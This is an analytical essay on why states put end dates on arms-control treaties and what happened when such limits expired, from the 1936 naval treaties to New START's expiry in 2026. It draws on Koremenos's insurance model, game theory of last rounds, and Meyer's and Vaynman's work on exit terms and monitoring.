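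West Germany feared that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would keep its industry from staying abreast of modern technology. Switzerland thought a permanent promise hardly conceivable in a field that was changing so fast. It added that countries without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own arms. The Italian delegate compared an unlimited treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst. Italy proposed a term of unstated length that would renew automatically, except for states that gave six months' notice of leaving.

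The Soviet Union refused to make leaving so easy after the first term. The final joint draft therefore dropped that exit and set the term at 25 years, although West Germany had wanted five to ten. Mohamed Shaker, who wrote a detailed history of the negotiations, suggests that the negotiators chose 25 because the nuclear age was about 25 years old. Under Article X, a conference would then decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, with no option to let it end.

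By 1995 the European governments that had asked for the time limit no longer needed it. The main resistance to making the treaty permanent came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, many of which thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. Onderco lists three alternatives that would have kept up the pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. Under a "green-light" rolling extension, the treaty would have been renewed for another fixed period only if the parties voted for it. Under a "red-light" extension, it would have continued unless they voted to stop it. Under a conditional extension, its survival would have depended on progress towards agreed goals.

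The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995, and 175 of the 178 parties attended, according to the Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995). A simple majority was enough, but the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* notes that the parties wanted consensus, if possible, on such an important decision. On 11 May they extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. The draft decision published by the United Nations (1995) rests on the finding that "a majority exists among States party to the Treaty for its indefinite extension", so a government that disliked the outcome could let it pass without endorsing it. In return, the parties adopted a stronger review process and a set of principles and objectives on non-proliferation and disarmament.

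This history matches the model's basic pattern of a limited term, a period of experience and then a permanent agreement. Some early fears proved groundless, such as the worry that the treaty would obstruct European integration. But Onderco also attributes the change in Europe to conventional military help and credible promises of protection from the United States, and to several European countries coming to see nuclear weapons as undesirable. These developments made the treaty more acceptable, but they did not result from experience with it.

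What some countries learned in the treaty's first 25 years also made them less willing to extend it. The non-aligned critics had concluded that one side had not kept its part of the bargain. The end of the term gave them a chance to demand something in return for staying, and they had no such chance after 1995. They could still complain at review conferences or withdraw, but the treaty would continue without their votes.

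### A term as insurance

Learning can remove uncertainty about how an agreement works, but it cannot prevent later shocks. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) therefore treats a limited term as insurance against them. States sign the best agreement they can with the information they have, knowing that later events may change what each gets from it. They may not sign at all if they expect to be stuck with a bad outcome. The model predicts that states are more likely to choose a limited term when uncertainty is greater, they are more averse to risk and limiting the term is less burdensome.

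An invented example shows how these three factors interact. Suppose an agreement produces gains worth 10 in each period, which two states divide equally. After the first period, a shock will leave one state with 9 and the other with 1, and neither knows in advance which it will be. Each still expects 5 on average. But if a state values its gains by their square root, a standard way to represent dislike of risk, it values an even chance of 9 or 1 the same as a certain 4 (the average of √9 and √1 is 2, which is √4). It would therefore give up as much as 1 to keep the equal division. If renegotiating would reduce each state's gains by less than 1, the states should limit the term, and if by more, they should accept the risk. With a milder shock that left them with 8 and 2, each would give up at most 0.5.

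Koremenos assumes, as this example does, that the states can agree to restore the balance. The state that gained from the shock might prefer to keep its 9. It has a reason to renegotiate if the alternative is no agreement, but how much it gives up depends on how badly each state needs one.

The coffee trade went through a series of such renegotiations. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that the limited term made a compromise possible, because each side could accept the quotas for a few years. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent under the first agreement to 30.8 percent under the last. Each agreement ended, but the cooperation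 continued for about 25 years. Koremenos concludes that researchers should measure how long states cooperate instead of how long any single text stays in force.

The 2005 article tested its predictions on a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and the results strongly supported them. The sample later grew to 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. One group of researchers recorded the problem each agreement addressed and another recorded its provisions, so that nobody could infer the uncertainty from the presence of a time limit.

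Two of the four subjects, economics and the environment, fit the theory well. *The Continent of International Law*, a working paper based on 145 agreements (Koremenos 2009), reports that 80 percent of the economic agreements dealt with serious uncertainty about future conditions, compared with 48 percent of the environmental ones. In the larger sample, more than 80 percent of economic agreements had a limited term, compared with just over half of environmental ones.

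Security agreements fit this pattern less well. The working paper found serious uncertainty in 68 percent of them, but Onderco, citing the 2005 study, reports that only about half had limited terms and that the average term was five years. The working paper covered only 25 security agreements, and many of the security agreements in the full sample carried out the Mutual Security Act of 1951, an American law on aid to friendly countries. The test is therefore good evidence about treaties in general but much weaker evidence about limits between military rivals.

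Two other political scientists, Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam, have criticised this kind of research for treating each agreement in isolation. They argue that earlier agreements between the same parties also affect the design of a new one. States that have dealt with each other before know more about each other, so they may need less insurance.

The nuclear treaties support the general point. The Moscow Treaty could leave out verification partly because START I was still in force, a reason nobody could infer from the treaty's subject or the amount of uncertainty in 2002. But experience did not lead the two countries to accept longer terms. New START, the more direct successor to START I, had a shorter term than START I. By 2010 the parties understood very well how such limits worked, but they could not know which weapons, rivals and governments the next decade would bring. Insurance against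 that kind of uncertainty is the better explanation for the time limit.

### Shorter terms and faster talks

A limited term may also help states reach agreement sooner. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, a research note from 2014, reports that in a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those without a limited term took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise expected to be short-lived.

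The theory behind the finding comes from the political scientist James Fearon, whose work Koremenos summarises in the 2009 paper. When states expect an agreement to last, the threat of losing it helps to deter them from cheating. But expecting it to last also gives them more reason to hold out for better terms. If a state values each year's gains at 90 percent of the previous year's, one extra unit of gain per year is worth about 4.1 units over five years and 10 if it continues forever. A negotiator therefore has more than twice as much reason to keep bargaining over that unit in a permanent treaty as in a five-year one.

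The comparison does not prove that adding an end date would halve the time any particular negotiation takes. Governments in a hurry may choose short terms, and simple subjects may produce agreements that are both quick and temporary. Among nuclear treaties with end dates, the Moscow Treaty took less than five months to negotiate and START I took nine years. The Moscow Treaty was quick mainly because the parties left out counting rules and inspections. A sunset clause removes one reason for delay, but negotiators who want detailed rules still have to agree on them.

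### The last-round problem

The classic argument against a fixed term is that states have no reason to cooperate in the last round, which can prevent cooperation in every earlier round too. Suppose two states each decide in every round whether to restrain themselves or arm. The first number in each cell of the table is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
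|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to mutual arming (2 each). But in a single round, A does better by arming, whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if B arms. The same is true for B.

Now suppose the treaty lasts exactly ten rounds. In round ten, neither state has a later reward to protect, so both arm. In round nine, each knows that the other will arm next time whatever happens now, so it gains nothing from restraint and both arm again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so two perfectly rational states would never cooperate.

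An uncertain ending changes the result. Let r be the probability that the parties renew the treaty after each round, and let d be the value of the next round relative to this one, like δ in Coe and Vaynman's model. Suppose also that if one state cheats, the other responds by arming in every later round. Cheating gains 1 now, because the cheat gets 4 instead of 3. In every later round in which the treaty would have survived, it loses 1, because the cheat gets 2 instead of 3. The next round's loss counts for d × r, the one after that for (d × r)², and so on. The total is:

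dr + (dr)² + (dr)³ + … = dr / (1 − dr)

Restraint can hold if this loss is at least as large as the gain of 1, which is true when d × r is at least one half. If d is 0.9, the chance of renewing the treaty must be at least 56 percent each time. With a 50 percent chance, d × r is 0.45 and each state does better by cheating.

This threshold applies when the treaty comes up for renewal after every round. Suppose instead that each round is a year and the treaty is renewed every ten years. The temptation to cheat is greatest in the tenth year, but renewal would bring ten more years of mutual restraint. With d still at 0.9, a renewal chance of about 16 percent is enough to deter both states from cheating in that year, and they have even more to lose in earlier years. Longer terms therefore make cheating less attractive as long as renewal remains possible. If the parties know that it is impossible,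 cooperation again unravels from the last year back to the first.

New START came close to that case after 2021, when the parties had used its only extension. Public evidence suggests that Russia stayed close to the limit even after inspections stopped, although the simple model implies that both sides should have started cheating at once. The parties may have hoped for a successor treaty, and that hope would have worked like a chance of renewal. The model probably also leaves out some important reasons for restraint.

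Two countries continue to deal with each other after a treaty's legal obligations expire. A government that cheats in the treaty's last year can still face an arms buildup or sanctions the year after, and its rival may refuse to sign another agreement.

The model also assumes that payoffs are fixed and that restraint always means giving something up. In 2002 both governments wanted to reduce their forces anyway, so arming beyond the limit would not have been worth 4 to them. If cheating on a restrained rival is worth less than 3, neither government is tempted to cheat, even in the last round.

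The model also ignores how long arming takes. A state that starts building missiles a year before expiry may have nothing to deploy until the limit is gone, so it gains little from breaking the treaty early. It may gain more from lawful preparation, such as training crews or building factories that the treaty does not restrict. Such preparation creates an overhang, which is unused capacity that builds up under a limit and can be used as soon as the limit ends. The danger then shifts from cheating before expiry to a rush to arm after it. The model also assumes that each state immediately sees what the other has done. If cheating stays hidden for several rounds, the cheating state gains more before punishment begins, so d × r has to be higher.

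Finally, the model treats the chance of renewal as fixed, while in Koremenos's work it depends on the treaty's design. Even under a permanent treaty, r can be below 1, because a party that comes to dislike the terms can withdraw or break them. Suppose that a rigid permanent treaty has a 60 percent chance of surviving each round, and a renegotiable one with an end date has an 80 percent chance. With d at 0.9, d × r is 0.54 for the permanent treaty and 0.72 for the renegotiable one, so the renegotiable treaty gives both states more reason to keep their word. The permanent treaty would have the higher value if its members were content with its terms or if renegotiation was likely to fail.

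## What happened when temporary or informal limits ended

If the last-round argument is right, states should cheat shortly before a limit ends or rush to arm shortly afterwards. Seven limits that ended between 1936 and 2026 provide a rough check. In some cases the parties replaced the limit or informally kept to the old numbers, and in others they abandoned it.

### Battleships after 1936

Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty on 29 December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, which limited smaller warships, expired on the same day. Japan wanted the same ceiling as Britain and the United States. In 1922 it had accepted a limit on battleship tonnage three-fifths as high as theirs. Its notice required a conference, which Japan attended but walked out of in January 1936.

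Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement that March. It limited the size of each ship and its guns but no longer the number of ships. In 1938, after Japan refused to reveal what it was building, they raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

Japanese designers had used the notice period to plan the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. Japan laid it down in November 1937, and it joined the fleet in December 1941. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so, and the first entered service in late 1940. The race therefore started at once, but the first finished ship took nearly four years.

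The treaty's end resulted from worsening relations more than it caused them. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933. The notice clause gave the other navies two years' warning, but Japan's designers also had that time to prepare.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. They stopped without a signed agreement or inspections. When President Eisenhower's pledge expired at the end of 1959, he said the United States was free to resume but would announce any test in advance. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to resume first. The pause lasted another 20 months on that basis.

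At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began on 1 September. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States responded within two weeks, but only with small underground tests, and resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962. The nuclear powers set off 178 explosions in 1962, more than in any other year.

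The Soviet Union must have prepared its series of 50 tests during the talks, because nobody can improvise that many. Preparation broke no promise and was hard to see from outside. In March 1962 President Kennedy complained of "secret preparations" and said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. In August 1963 the two sides agreed to a treaty that partly replaced the moratorium by banning tests everywhere except underground.

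### The SALT limits, 1977 to 1986

The SALT I Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977, before its successor was ready. In the preceding weeks, each government had stated separately that it would respect the limits during the talks if the other did the same. Neither rushed to build launchers, but both continued to fit missiles with more warheads, which the freeze had never restricted.

SALT II followed in 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. The Federation of American Scientists cites this case to show that politics could disrupt arms control even in that period. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II, promised in 1982 not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he retired an older missile submarine so that a new one would not push the United States over a ceiling.

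In May 1986 Reagan ended the policy of informally observing SALT II, citing Soviet violations. On 28 November the United States deployed one more bomber with cruise missiles than the treaty would have permitted. The treaty never took effect and would have expired on 31 December 1985, so informal observance lasted 11 months past that date. Launcher numbers did not surge afterward, and the two countries signed the INF Treaty a year later. But SALT II mainly limited launchers, and both sides had added thousands of warheads while observing it, so they had given up less than it might seem.

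### The gap after START I

The day before START I lapsed in December 2009, Presidents Obama and Medvedev said they would keep working together in the spirit of the treaty. Neither country visibly built up its forces in the 14 months before New START took effect. In the first declarations under the new treaty, the United States reported 1,800 deployed warheads and Russia 1,537. START I had allowed each country 6,000, although it counted warheads differently.

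One loss was permanent. American monitors left their post at the Russian missile factory at Votkinsk, and New START did not bring them back.

### The Iran deal and the dispute over its sunsets

Opponents of the 2015 Iran deal objected above all to its end dates. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress in March 2015 that the restrictions would lapse in about a decade and leave Iran with a large, lawful enrichment industry. Obama conceded part of this a month later, saying that after 13 to 15 years, the time Iran would need to produce material for one bomb could shrink almost to zero.

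Supporters answered that this time was only two or three months before the deal, and that the deal would lengthen it to about a year for at least a decade. Iran's promise never to build nuclear weapons and its membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no end date. When the limits lapsed, other governments would have the same options as in 2015 and would know more about Iran's programme. The dispute was largely about whether more pressure could have produced permanent limits, or whether accepting end dates was the only way to get any limits at all.

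The deal collapsed before its main limits were due to expire, so events did not settle the question. President Trump left it in May 2018, citing the sunset clauses as one reason. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent; the deal would have capped enrichment at 3.67 percent until 2031. By June 2025 it had more than 440 kilograms of this material, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The American exit led, ten years early, to much of what critics had feared from the sunsets. A critic could reply that Iran would have reached the same point lawfully in the 2030s, and with a richer economy.

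One of the end dates did influence events. Under the UN resolution that endorsed the deal, any participant could restore the old UN sanctions without facing a veto, but this right would expire on 18 October 2025. In June of that year Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors. Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day procedure on 28 August, and the sanctions returned in late September, three weeks before the deadline. The three governments had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors and returned to talks, but without a postponement they would have lost the right by waiting.

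On 18 October Iran, Russia and China declared that the resolution and all its restrictions had expired. Western governments hold that the restored sanctions remain in force and have no end date. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents had deep differences over Iran when they met in November, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and their joint declaration did not mention the conflict.

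### The end of New START

New START could not be extended a second time, but the parties could still observe its limits after it expired, as they had done in 1977. On 22 September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for one year after expiry if the United States did too. The offer included no verification. Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me", but his government never replied formally. In January he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires," and promised a better agreement, as quoted in The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires*.

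The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day the news site Axios reported that American and Russian officials, meeting in Abu Dhabi for talks on Ukraine, had discussed observing the limits informally for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed that they had discussed arms control and saw a need for early negotiations. But he said any extension would have to be formal and that it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*. The objection was odd, since Putin himself had offered voluntary restraint. The Abu Dhabi meetings did reopen a high-level channel between the two militaries that had been closed since 2021.

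Russia's position then shifted within a week. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) declared that neither party was still bound by the treaty or by any "symmetrical declarations" about it. It also defended the 2023 suspension on two grounds that treaty law recognises, a fundamental change of circumstances and a material breach by the other side. On 11 February, however, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia was still observing the limits and would do so "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

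The United States made no matching promise. On 17 February, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw was asked whether the two countries were quietly keeping to the limits. He replied, "I know of no such agreement", according to RFE/RL's *New START*, and added that the treaty no longer bound the United States. Russia's restraint therefore depends on a condition that the United States has not agreed to meet.

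### The American case for including China

Trump called New START badly negotiated and said Russia had grossly violated it, but his officials mostly argued that it covered too little. Yeaw divided nuclear forces into six blocks, the long-range and shorter-range forces of the United States, Russia and China, and said the treaty had covered only two. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's three principles, summarised in RFE/RL's *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms As Treaty With Russia Expires* (2026), were that arms control should include more than two countries, should not overlook violations, and should proceed from a position of strength. Rubio pointed out that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and was heading for more than 1,000 by 2030.

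Some American claims about China go further. In October 2025 Trump said that China would be equal in nuclear weapons within five years. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which thinks extending New START would have been foolish, infers from this that China is now adding about 200 warheads a year. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China's stockpile grew from around 600 to about 620 during 2025. Even at 200 a year, China would have some 1,600 warheads in 2031, close to the number the United States has deployed today but less than half of the American stockpile of about 3,700.

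China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said on 6 February that China would not join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage because its forces were not on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia. He urged Washington to accept Putin's offer. The Federation of American Scientists says it is unclear what the United States would give up in return for Chinese limits. One possibility is the more ambitious parts of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield.

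The case for including China does not explain why the United States turned down a one-year freeze with Russia. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, told The Moscow Times that Washington could have kept the limits for a year while it sought a deal with China. Trump said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, argued that an American and Russian build-up would encourage China to speed up its own.

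A better argument for refusing Putin's offer was the lack of inspections. Thomas Wright, a White House official under President Biden, called New START after 2023 a "zombie extension" and said the United States should not have observed the limits without demanding that inspections resume. Putin's offer would have extended the limits, still without inspections. But the United States gained no inspections by refusing, and it gave up a public Russian commitment that did not depend on Russia's guesses about what Washington would do next.

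### From expiry to Shenzhen

Little changed in the following months. Putin said on 1 October 2026 that Russia was ready to return to talks on strategic arms, but it had received no answer to its proposals. On 20 October Peskov called for talks to resume urgently. According to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026), Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that no bilateral dialogue was taking place, only occasional conversations between senior officials at international events. That month, however, Trump told the American channel Newsmax that the United States was talking to both Russia and China about denuclearisation, according to 24 Chasa's *САЩ обсъжда с Русия и Китай ядреното разоръжаване*. The accounts may differ mainly over what counts as talks.

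Trump insisted on putting nuclear weapons on the agenda when he met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November. Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026) prints their four-point joint declaration in full. In the fourth point, the only one about nuclear weapons, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date for the dialogue and no limit on any weapon. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

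In Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball calls the promise of dialogue among the United States, Russia and China useful but "woefully insufficient". The three countries made a stronger statement with Britain and France in 2022, and the five have held a regular nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Kimball writes that as of December 2026 there were no negotiations with Russia or China in any format. Still, China's signature is a small change, because it had long resisted formal nuclear discussions with the United States.

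### Has either side exceeded the old limits?

No public evidence shows that either country has clearly exceeded the New START limits since February. The evidence is thin, though, because the last officially declared figures are more than three years old. The table compares them with estimates for early 2026 by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists. The declared figures come from the Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank in Moscow.

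| | New START limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads, last declared | 1,550 | 1,419 (March 2023) | 1,549 (September 2022) |
| Deployed missiles and bombers, last declared | 700 | 662 | 540 |
| All launchers and bombers, last declared | 800 | 800 | 759 |
| Estimated warheads on missiles, early 2026 | Part of the 1,550 | About 1,370 | About 1,596 |
| Estimated weapons at bomber bases, early 2026 | Not counted; each deployed bomber counts as one | About 300 | About 200 |

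In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, but conclude that it "appears to remain below the limits". They attribute the difference to weapons stored at bomber bases, which they count and the treaty did not. This explains most of the gap but not all of it, because their figures for land-based and submarine missiles (892 and 704) add up to 1,596, which is 46 above the limit of 1,550 before any bombers are counted. An excess of 3 percent in an outside estimate is too small to prove a violation, though it fits the American finding that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit at times in 2024. The estimate dates from March 2026, so it describes forces that Russia had built up before the treaty expired.

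Estimates of Russia's deployed warheads were already rising before New START expired. Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch* reports a fourth consecutive annual rise, from 1,588 in 2022 to 1,796 in January 2026, using figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Kristensen and Korda, who produced those figures, attribute the latest rise mainly to a reassessment of Russian deployments.

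The American warhead total was well below the limit. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole deployed force at about 1,770 warheads, including the weapons at bomber bases and 100 bombs in Europe that the treaty did not cover.

Reports conflict on whether the United States has begun adding weapons to its submarines. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* reported on 10 February 2026 that the Navy had begun to put more missiles on some submarines. The Nightly's *US President Donald Trump in no rush* says only that the Navy was preparing to deploy more warheads on them. The second version is more likely, because the money Congress provided for reopening closed launch tubes was for work after 1 March.

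The Air Force has also been preparing to put more warheads on its missiles. A Minuteman III flew with two warheads in a test on 3 March, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026), and Congress has ordered the Pentagon to plan for loading more. The test itself did not add to the deployed force. In August two senior officials previewed a review of American nuclear forces. According to Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), they favoured more short-range options but did not say whether the long-range force would grow.

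The United States may exceed the launcher limit first. In 2023 it declared 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed. If that number has not changed, reopening the four closed tubes on one submarine would raise it to 804, even if the Navy left them empty. This limit is among the central limits covered by Lavrov's condition, so Russia could respond to the first reopening by ending its own restraint. Russia's offer was for one year in any case, and Putin is due to reconsider it in 2027.

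### The seven endings compared

| Limit | How it ended | What took its place | What forces did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Japan's notice in 1934; ended in 1936 | A weaker treaty without Japan | New battleships begun within a day; first in service after almost four years |
| Test moratorium | Soviet Union resumed in 1961 | Partial test ban in 1963 | More than 50 Soviet tests in about two months |
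| SALT I Interim Agreement | Expired in 1977 | Parallel statements, then SALT II | No rush to build launchers; warheads kept growing |
| SALT II, observed informally | United States stopped in 1986 | START I, after five years | A small excess at first, no surge |
| START I | Expired in 2009 | New START, after 14 months | No visible build-up |
| Iran deal | American exit in 2018; Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 | Restored UN sanctions, which Iran rejects | 60 percent enrichment within three years of the exit |
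| New START | Expired in 2026 | Conditional Russian restraint only | No clear excess after ten months; American preparations to upload |

Forces grew fastest where one party already wanted more than the limit allowed and had prepared for its end. Japan had a battleship design ready, the Soviet Union had a series of nuclear tests ready, and Iran had stored its centrifuges and kept its engineers employed. When limits expired in 1977 and 2009, both sides were negotiating a successor and had little to gain from a sudden build-up, so the old limits mattered less than the prospect of new ones. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in more than how much the parties wanted to arm. Because a test series takes weeks and a battleship takes years, equally determined parties would have exceeded the old limits at very different speeds.

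None of the three cases of rapid growth began with a scheduled expiry. Japan gave notice, the Soviet Union broke a promise that had no end date, and the United States left the Iran deal years before its limits ran out. The three limits that reached their scheduled end, in 1977, 2009 and 2026, have not led to rapid growth so far. This is only weak evidence for sunset clauses, because a party that badly wants to arm is likely to leave early, so the limits that last until their scheduled end tend to be the ones that constrain the parties least.

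New START also shows how hard it is to separate the effect of an expiry from the effect of bad relations. Kristensen and Korda blame the expiry for eliminating official data on deployed forces, but Russia's suspension had already cut off most of it. The expiry itself removed the legal framework under which inspections and data exchanges could have resumed. China's build-up and the American and Russian modernisation programmes began while the treaty was in force, and by 2024 American officials were discussing a larger deployed force.

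Poor relations would probably have prevented a successor to New START even if the treaty had ended on a different date. Two days before it expired, Ryabkov said that talks on strategic stability would require far-reaching changes in the overall American approach to Russia. If the treaty had allowed another five-year extension, the most likely result would have been more years of limits without inspections, which is close to what Russia offered and says it is now observing.

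The clearest effect of New START's expiry is on what the United States may legally do. While the treaty lasted, the Navy could not reopen its submarine tubes without removing launchers elsewhere, and Congress timed the money for this work to become available less than a month after the treaty ended. NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) reported that experts did not expect an immediate arms race but thought this could change. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told a Senate committee that if Washington started adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could quickly get ahead.

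## Why states accept reversible and unverified limits

When New START expired, the United States had spare warheads and room for them on its missiles because it had never agreed to give up either permanently. Russia accepted those terms in 2002 and again in 2010, although they left it facing a large American reserve. A limit is worth less to one side if the other can easily reverse it or if nobody can check it, which raises the question of why either side would sign.

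### Keeping an option open

Suppose a government is considering a cut of 1,000 warheads, which its rival would match. It sees a 70 percent chance that relations stay calm, in which case the cut is worth 10 to it in money saved and danger avoided. If relations turn hostile, a 30 percent chance, the cut is worth −40 because the government would be without the warheads. A permanent cut then has an expected value of −5 (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40), so the government refuses.

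Suppose the government can store the warheads instead, which lowers its payoff by 1. If relations turn hostile, it puts the warheads back and loses only 10, for the work of restoring them and the months of weakness until that is done. The expected value is now 3 (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 − 1), so the government accepts. The right to reverse the cut is therefore worth 8 to it. It would accept the permanent cut only if it put the risk of hostility at 20 percent or less, but it would accept the reversible one at any risk up to 45 percent.

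Koremenos argues similarly that end dates can persuade states to sign when they fear that circumstances will change. For warheads, the best evidence is still that the United States preferred reversible cuts in 2002.

The rival can also reverse its cuts. If it can re-arm first, the government's loss from hostility may be much more than 10, and above 20 even the reversible cut is not worth making. The gain in calm times shrinks too, because the government's military plans must still account for the rival's stored warheads. Reversibility is therefore worth most to the side that can re-arm faster, which in 2002 was the United States.

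### States that expect to grow stronger

A state may also want an easy exit because it expects to be able to demand better terms later. Meyer, a legal scholar, argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* that such a state gives up some of that advantage by signing an agreement that is hard to leave. It will therefore often require either a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out before joining, such as a sunset clause, a withdrawal clause or a weaker legal form.

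Suppose two states divide gains worth 100 in each decade. The rising state can bargain for 30 now but expects to get 50 in the next decade. A 20-year treaty that fixed its share at 30 per decade would give it 60 in total, while two ten-year treaties would give it 80. The other state could make up the difference by offering 40 in both decades or by letting the treaty end after ten years. The shorter treaty has an advantage if nobody is sure that the rising state will grow stronger, because a larger fixed share would compensate it for growth that might not happen.

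Japan, for example, accepted a lower naval ceiling than Britain and the United States in 1922, and used the treaty's exit clause once it wanted equality.

China is the obvious case today. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) cites a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035, up from about 620 now. Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at the American think tank Defense Priorities, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in October 2026 that China had made clear it was not interested in discussing reductions because it has far fewer weapons. She thought China and the United States could discuss a moratorium on nuclear tests, keeping nuclear weapons out of space, and exchanging information, though none of these would stop the Chinese force from growing.

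If Meyer is right, China would want either a ceiling well above its present force or a way to leave the agreement early. A common ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would be high enough, because on this projection China's whole stockpile would still be below 1,550 in 2035. But for the same reason, the ceiling would hardly restrain China before then.

The established state's reasons for agreeing to an easy exit are less clear. It would get its rival's restraint only while the rival was weak. It might sign if it badly needed a quiet decade, or if it also expected to gain ground. Meyer's argument therefore explains what a rising state asks for better than what it gets. The Moscow Treaty is also a weak test of the argument. The United States wanted the easy exit and its position relative to Russia was improving, which fits the argument. But American officials mostly talked about threats they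 could not foresee, which are a reason to want an easy exit whether or not a country is rising.

### Uncertainty about a rival's politics

Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that doubt about a rival often makes agreement possible, and that the amount of monitoring depends on what the two states believed about each other beforehand.

In the simplest version, a rival has either a strong or a weak incentive to break a deal. A state is most uncertain when it puts the chance of a strong incentive at 50 percent. At 10 percent it is confident that the rival will comply, and at 90 percent that the rival will cheat. Friendly states need no treaty because they can rely on informal restraint and save the cost of monitoring. If they become less sure of each other, they hedge by signing a formal agreement with light reporting. States that expect cheating sign nothing. If they become less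 sure the rival will cheat, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring.

The same calculation can produce both results, as an invented example shows. A deal is worth 10 to a state if its rival keeps it, and having no deal is worth zero. If the rival cheats, the state loses 10 without monitoring, 6 with light reporting and 3 with intrusive inspections. Reporting itself lowers the state's payoff by 0.5, and inspections lower it by 1.5, including the harm from the secrets they reveal.

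| Believed chance of cheating | No monitoring | Light reporting | Intrusive inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.2 | Informal restraint |
| 30% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 | Lightly monitored agreement |
| 60% | −2.0 | −0.1 | 0.7 | Intrusively monitored agreement |
| 90% | −8.0 | −4.9 | −3.2 | No deal |

Both states have become less certain about whether their rivals will cheat, and that is enough to change which agreements they sign. The state that puts the chance of cheating at 30 percent still thinks its rival is probably honest, and the state that puts it at 60 percent still thinks its rival will probably cheat.

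Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval is an important source of such doubt, because a new leader or a wave of unrest may or may not change foreign policy. The book's dataset contains about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713, under a broad definition that includes demilitarised zones and the Treaty of Versailles. Its measures of upheaval include changes of leader and cabinet, demonstrations, riots and strikes. Vaynman had already tested the idea in a doctoral dissertation (2014) on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership change and unrest both made an agreement more likely after controlling for other causes, and their effect on monitoring depended on the two states' earlier relations.

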